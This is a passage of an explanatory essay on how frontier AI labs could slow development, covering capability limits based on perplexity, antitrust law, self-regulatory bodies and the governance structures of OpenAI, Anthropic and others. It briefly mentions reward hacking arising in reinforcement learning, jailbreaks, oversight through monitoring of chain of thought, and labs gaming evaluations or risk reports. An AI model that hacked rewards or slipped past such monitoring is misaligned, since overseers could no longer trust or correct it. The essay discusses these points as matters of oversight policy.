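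Critics consider the wait too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström ridicules the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits, because researchers can carry on with the previous model during each wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI makes a similar objection to the longer wait in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), arguing that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

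Others worry about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably which models will be dangerous. Case-by-case approval could then let companies carry on as before with official endorsement. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any risk report a law might specify. He points out that Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

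Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, agreed with many of the proposals but did not believe Anthropic would fight for them. He noted that the only federal bill it had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make legislation one of his top priorities. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Those terms would make capture less profitable, because companies could not use a weak federal law to escape stricter state laws or liability. So far the terms appear only in an essay. Bullock has proposed a fair test, in which somebody drafts the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic then declares publicly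 whether it supports it.

### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

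The labs would need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score is better. A model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

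log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, because it would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that labs agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring,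 such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought.

Perplexity has two attractions as a basis for limits. Developers can often predict it from smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a lab could tell before training whether a model was likely to cross the limit. It is also harder to outgrow than most tests, because models do not reach a perfect score. But Pachocki admits to four weaknesses:

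- Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including the use of chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small gains in the score may hide large gains in ability.

Leaving out later training is the most serious of these for a limit on development. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would also encourage labs to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, the stage in which reward hacking develops.

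Comparing different labs' models is difficult but possible. OpenAI tested its models on its own private computer code, which most rivals cannot use. Microsoft had permission to use it and divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For other labs, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested using new test texts and scoring models by the amount of text they predict rather than by the token. A neutral body would have to keep those texts secret, since a lab could otherwise train on them, or avoid training on similar material to make its model look weaker.

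METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for limits and hoped other labs would publish theirs. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named one. Anthropic may also have a legal reason for keeping quiet. It has just sold shares to the public, so its communications are restricted until 14 December, and publishing a figure that was not in its prospectus could invite lawsuits.

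OpenAI's plan and Amodei's would both stop a lab at a given level of capability until its safeguards caught up. They differ mainly over enforcement. Amodei would give an agency the power to block a model, whereas OpenAI has proposed shared standards without a penalty. Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In the two-lab game, a common measure can raise p, but a lab does better by waiting only once somebody has also reduced the reward for racing.

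### When slowing down together is illegal

In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can delay its own model, but two competing labs that agree to delay theirs are keeping better products from their customers, and courts treat agreements to restrict output as among the worst violations. Companies can face fines of $100 million, executives can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Antitrust law therefore lowers the payoff of 3 that each lab gets when both wait.

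A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to stop competing for the sake of safety would be in a similar position. They would have a better case if they agreed only on common safety tests, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

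Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree on the pace of development, because such an agreement can delay safety equipment as easily as it can delay a hazard. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

Uncertainty discourages even modest cooperation. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about Chinese companies copying their models, but shared less than they might have because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The labs have several ways to reduce the risk:

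- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer does not stop customers or state governments from suing.
- **A government-sponsored agreement.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government supervises. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but applying it to slower AI development would stretch its purpose.
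- **An exemption from Congress.** The Year 2000 Act of 1998 is a precedent for sharing information, but its exemption did not cover cuts in output.
- **A legal requirement to wait.** If a law obliges every lab to wait, the labs do not have to agree on anything among themselves. Amodei's waiting period would work in this way.

### Supervised self-regulation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American stockbroking firms, is a compromise between a private agreement and direct government control. It writes rules for the firms, examines their records, and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties.

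Government supervision also helps protect agreements between competitors from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off his private telephone lines to its members without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC did oversee, from an antitrust suit.

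An AI version might require every large developer to join a body that set common tests and placed evaluators in each lab. A federal agency would approve the limits and could overrule the body. Experts from the labs would help write the tests, as nuclear operators help INPO, but a lab could not leave if it disliked the result. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a less ambitious proposal already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would make frontier developers submit to review by independent verification organisations. The bill would also override state laws on frontier safety, a step Amodei opposes.

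Finance also shows how such a body can be captured. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers who were coordinating their prices, and had let them gain too much influence over it. The body then had to separate its regulatory work from its market business. The SEC corrected the problem only after investors had been overcharged for years. An AI body would be more vulnerable because there are only a handful of frontier labs, whereas FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. If two labs threatened to withhold cooperation, the body could hardly function. It would need funding that members could not cut off, and an agency with enough experts to check its work.

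### China and the labs that stay out

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that Chinese labs would continue. This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause. He thinks American labs lead by 6 to 12 months. If Chinese labs did not slow down at all, and every 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, that lead would last for two to four generations of models.

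American labs would probably lose less of their lead than that, partly because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to copy. Labs could also use the time to protect their model weights, since a rival that stole them could catch up almost immediately. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. The objection is still a good argument against an indefinite pause by one country, but it is much weaker against a wait of two or three months that an agency could shorten if a rival got too close.

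An agreement that included China would need better inspection. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the kind of agreement Anthropic had in mind, let each side inspect the other's bases and count the missiles the other destroyed. A training run produces no comparable object to count, and an inspector with enough access to measure a model's capability might also learn how to build it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but much easier than verifying a limit.

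American labs that refuse to join are a simpler problem, at least legally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined Google DeepMind and xAI in endorsing Amodei's first call to slow down, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. A voluntary agreement would reward any lab that stayed out, like the payoff of 4 in the game. Congress could remove the option of staying out. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes a draft law that would bind every company that has trained a frontier model and earns at least $500 million a year, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A well-funded new lab could train a dangerous model before it earned that much, so a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be safer than one based on revenue alone.

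## What company law and ownership allow a lab to put first

No American law yet requires a frontier lab to hold back a model, so a lab that wants to do so has to find the authority in its own structure. Suppose a lab's directors want to withhold a finished model for six months, at a cost of $10 billion in lost sales. Company law determines whose interests they may consider and who can sue them, while ownership determines who can replace them.

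### What directors owe in an ordinary company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever they do business, so Delaware's courts set the rules for their directors. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, act in good faith and put the company ahead of their private interests. In an ordinary company, they must also ultimately aim to make money for the shareholders. But judges rarely second-guess how directors pursue that aim, because under the business judgment rule a court leaves a decision alone if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed that it would benefit the company.

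An ordinary board could therefore justify withholding the model by arguing that a disaster would cost more than $10 billion. Lawsuits are a realistic fear, since OpenAI already faces several wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. But directors could lose in court if they admit that shareholders will never benefit from the decision. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had used a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

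Shareholders can also sue ordinary directors for neglecting safety. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of having no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The passengers' families had to bring separate cases, because directors' duties protect the company and its shareholders.

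### What a public benefit corporation must balance

In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic is now a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial company.

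The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. One board might withhold a $10 billion model because criminals could use it to build weapons. Another might release an identical model because hospitals want it and the income would pay for safety research. If both boards were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court would ask only whether any person of sound judgement could have approved each decision, and both would probably pass. Owning shares, even billions of dollars' worth, does not by itself give a director a conflict. This corporate form protects the first board from the complaint that it gave up profit, but it doesn't require the second board to withhold its model.

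Few people can challenge these decisions. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no right to sue over the balance. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, when it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Listing therefore lowered the threshold at Anthropic from 2% of the company, worth about $30 billion at the offering price, to $2 million of shares, which was fewer than 19,000 shares at the closing price on 30 November. Many more investors can now meet it, whether they think Anthropic is reckless or too cautious. In either case, the court would judge the directors by the same lenient test, which Delaware's courts have hardly had to apply.

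The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued the benefit, but the law does not require an outside audit. Since 2020 an ordinary majority of the votes has been enough to drop the status, unless the company's charter requires more.

### OpenAI as a charity with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and whose directors must serve its charitable purpose. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the whole organisation.

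On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

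Accounts of the directors' motives conflict. Gioino writes that they reportedly acted partly out of concern for safety, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out safety as the cause. Because the motives are disputed and the directors never tried to withhold a model, the crisis is poor evidence of what happens when a board does so. It is much better evidence that legal control of a lab is fragile when the staff can move together to a rival with plenty of computing power.

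Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They did not trust Altman to run a safe company, but he stayed while they and several safety researchers left. Fried is right about the outcome, although nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had left Altman in place.

### The terms OpenAI agreed in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the plan. In October 2025 the commercial operation became a public benefit corporation and dropped its cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,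 received 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

OpenAI accepted several conditions in return for the attorneys general not opposing the change:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures, including a halt to the release of a model that has met the company's own safety thresholds.
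- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

The rule about the mission goes well beyond Delaware's requirement to balance interests. If the directors regarded the six-month delay as a safety question, they would have to ignore the $10 billion, so safety is nearly the governing purpose of such decisions. But someone has to decide which questions the rule covers. A board could treat releasing a model as a safety question, and how much computing power safety research gets as an ordinary budget matter.

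The conditions also depend on people who have reasons not to use them. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names two exceptions, Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowered the company's value would also leave less money for charity. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, considered the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

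Fried is more pessimistic. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board and that its members were no more constrained than their predecessors in 2023. He was less concerned about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still required the Foundation to attend to safety. He also expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their terms if its structure made it harder to sell shares to the public.

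OpenAI's structure has survived one legal challenge. Elon Musk, who helped found the company, sued it, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its safety culture. Anthropic began as a for-profit company, so unlike OpenAI, it has never needed a settlement with the officials who supervise charities.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

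Anthropic relies instead on a body it designed, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. The Trust holds a special kind of share, Class T, which pays nothing and exists so that the Trust can elect directors.

The Trust gained its influence in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, and eventually three. The board later grew to seven, and the Trust may elect four of them. According to Kingston, a business ethicist who has followed the Trust, its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head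 of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

The majority lasted only about a month. Jay Kreps, another director, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trustees' delay in filling his seat, rather than any decision to abolish the majority, left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to withhold a model during those months and the others had disagreed, he could have released it.

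It has also been unclear who can overrule the Trust. Gioino reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end it and remove its directors. Fried considers this the best feature of the design, because trustees who fear dismissal will not push investors too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic's essay, sees the same power as a weakness and argues that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. But loops found no such override in the company's charter. The charter allows the Trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the Trust agrees, so any override would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

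The trustees' backgrounds matter because they will rarely have time to study a model themselves. The four in office at the time of the prospectus were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees could still choose directors with the expertise they lack.

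### What the prospectus changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It divides ownership into five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% in total at most | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few protected matters | No |
| F | The seven founders jointly, one share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
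| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust, one share | Elects a majority of directors | No |

The addition of Class F lets the founders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose and decide most other shareholder votes, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company, yet the founders hold just over half of the general votes. They decide how to cast the Class F votes by majority among themselves. If they cannot reach a majority, those votes follow the Class A holders' vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

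The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would then hold the most power in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also divide at that point into three groups elected in different years. Even without the Trust, an outsider who bought up Anthropic's shares would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

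Until then the founders may have more power than the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule it. If he is right, the trustees are supposed to check the decisions of people who can overrule them. That arrangement protects safety well from outside investors, but much less well if the founders start to cut corners.

Anthropic stated in the prospectus that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which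 consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust still chooses its own directors, but it is odd that a body created to make the board more independent of management also exempts the company from an independence requirement.

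### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to obtain its own legal structure. Its founders argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and discussed turning the lab into a separate entity with an independent board. They had already sold the company, so they could not insist on independence. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab two years later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes.

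Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of Meta's votes with roughly a seventh of its shares. No investor could remove him for supporting an expensive delay, but his record does not suggest that founder control makes a company cautious. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such matters at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg's votes allowed him to ignore those investors, who wanted more attention to safety.

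Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It gave up that status by May 2024 without announcing it, and reporters found out more than a year later. The company is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and which Musk still controls. Benefit status did little to constrain him, because a company's owners can drop the status whenever they have the votes.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would spare it the pressure of launches. Gioino notes that Sutskever did not give it a body like the Trust or the Foundation. Its protection comes from its strategy and his influence, both of which can change. Sutskever has since said that the company might release something earlier.

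### Withholding a model for six months

The table applies the $10 billion case to each company. Safe Superintelligence has not published the terms on which its investors bought their shares, so some of its entries are uncertain.

| Company | Who decides | Who can object formally | Who can replace the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company with no dominant owner | Chief executive, under the board | Any shareholder | Shareholders, at elections |
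| OpenAI | Chief executive, but the Foundation's committee can halt a release | Holders of 2% of the shares | The Foundation |
| Anthropic | Management, under the board | Holders of $2 million in shares | The Trust for four, the founders for three |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Any Alphabet shareholder | In effect, Page and Brin |
| Meta | In effect, Zuckerberg | Any shareholder | Zuckerberg |
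| SpaceXAI | In effect, Musk | SpaceX shareholders | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and his board | Private investors | Unknown |

A lab's decision to delay a model is least likely to be overturned when whoever holds most of the votes supports it. If Zuckerberg, Musk or Anthropic's founders decided to withhold a model, other shareholders could complain or sell, but would struggle to force a release. At a company with no dominant owner, an investment fund that opposed the delay could gather votes and replace the board at the next election.

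Imposing a delay on a chief executive who opposes it is much harder. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release even if Altman thought the model was safe enough. Ordinary shareholders could not vote the committee's members out, and a lawsuit over lost profits would be weak because the directors are not allowed to consider profit on safety questions. Staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, and the Foundation could replace the committee's members. The committee has not publicly overruled Altman, and OpenAI's leaders themselves decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

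At Anthropic, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three if all the seats were full and the matter needed only a simple majority, though Gioino reports that some board decisions need more. The founders could not use their Class F share to remove those four directors. But if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, they could ask employees to help overrule the Trust. Most employees own shares that might lose value during a long delay. But many of them joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and employees' special votes depend largely on the shares they have pledged to charity.

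Even if a board wins every vote, the company still has to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. If the payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe $22 billion to $32 billion over six months whether or not it released the model. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised roughly $107 billion more when it listed. It could therefore afford one six-month delay, especially as customers would keep paying for its existing models. Repeated delays would be harder to afford, because Anthropic made these commitments expecting rapid growth.

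### Whether investors punish caution

Investors had plenty of warning that Anthropic might put its mission ahead of profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the company's benefit status might lead some of them to pay less for the shares. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, in the largest offering on record. The structure evidently did not put off many buyers, though they may have paid for Anthropic's growth in spite of it, and nobody can observe what the same company would have been worth without the Trust.

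Founder control may appeal to investors. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly. However, the most sought-after companies find it easiest to impose this structure, so their success may have other causes. The comparison is also not about founders who gave up income for safety.

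Ben & Jerry's is the clearest case of investors resisting a mission. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli distributor. Several American states sold Unilever investments from their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights, and later separated from its ice cream business. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, use the case to argue that guardians of a mission can end up defeating it.

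The loss in value overstates the cost of the dispute, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 over an unpopular £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, including OpenAI and Anthropic, too few to establish a rule. Ben & Jerry's guardians were also in a weaker position than Anthropic's trustees, since Unilever owned the whole company and could sell it.

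According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, before it listed, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Investors who held shares at the time either accepted the delay or could not prevent it. Now that Anthropic is listed, a delay can lower its share price within minutes, which reduces the value of employees' pay and makes raising money more expensive, even if shareholders cannot win a vote.

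Anthropic's first test after the listing came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay. The shares rose from about $92 to $106.45, adding roughly $250 billion to the company's value, but this may not show that investors approved of the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indices, was adding Anthropic to its main global indices at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that copy those indices had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the delay.

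Those purchases could have moved the price a great deal, because only about 6% of Anthropic's shares were available to trade. A bank estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). That is nearly a quarter of what Anthropic sold to the public, although the estimate covers several indices, not only MSCI's. Tech Trenches put the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later. This is consistent with funds buying towards the close but does not prove that they caused the gain.

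Index purchases may not explain the whole rise either. MSCI had announced its decision more than a week earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined another big index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*. Anthropic's price had already swung widely, at one point falling below $83.

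Careful investors may already have known about the delay. The newsletter Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus, or at least had disclosed "recently" choosing to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The disclosure supports Anthropic's claim that it changed its plans, but does not include the original date. If it refers to the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, part of what Amodei announced was already in the share price.

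The rise is therefore consistent with investors welcoming the delay, ignoring it, or disliking it while index funds pushed the price up. The delay was also a mild test of investors' reactions, because it lasted only six weeks and the model was still months from sale. Customers also had something new to buy, since Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed. Withholding a finished model for six months while a rival sells a better one would be a harder test, and investors have not yet seen Anthropic do that.

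## Proposals to make safety a lab's governing purpose

Company law allows a frontier lab's directors to hold back a model but rarely obliges them to. People who want safety to govern a lab have therefore proposed ways to bind it. Some would require the lab to halt work when safeguards are not ready, and the most drastic would close it. Others reject the aim because they think that safety comes from competition, that talk of safety disguises a bid for market power, or that labs should first deal with the harm they already do.

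### Rules that halt the work

The smallest change is for a lab to promise not to train or release a model without the safeguards its safety framework requires. Managers make this promise before they have a finished model to sell, when they can judge the danger more calmly.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pause training or delay a release if it could not yet meet the level a model required. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level, which aims to stop people with a basic scientific education from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

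Some evidence suggests that the promise changed what the company did. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such frameworks in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its own. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with making the company's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners that sold the models had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is assessing a scheme he helped create, but he also wanted to loosen it, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate its effect.

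He is less sure that the policy had the right targets. It led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that the company underinvested in more ordinary security as a result. The incidents of 2026 partly support this concern, since Claude models reached real organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The difference is clearest for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal it or use it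 to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own development work, and a report that at least one outside expert reviews. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at about this level of capability. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause, possibly of several years.

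This threshold is not far off. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of AI, although the speedup and AI's contribution to it were measured against different baseline years.

According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic now commits to consider delaying if it leads the field and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. This is a much weaker commitment than pausing, and it no longer applies if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The July version of Anthropic's policy keeps the same structure.

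Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because the total danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

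*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points to another justification. If declaring a model dangerous triggers very expensive duties, a company has a reason not to do so, and its reports may understate the risk. Karnofsky adds that there can be a long period in which a lab cannot show that a model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous. More than nine months after applying the third level, and despite an expensive trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that the public would see a pause in such conditions as crying wolf.

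These are serious arguments, but accepting them removes the rule in the situation where it would have had the most effect. Anthropic already had rivals when it wrote the original policy. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not adopt similar commitments, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. When METR first described such frameworks, it suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if its rivals did. But the developer would have had to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that announcement, so METR's clause would have been harder to use than the present policy.

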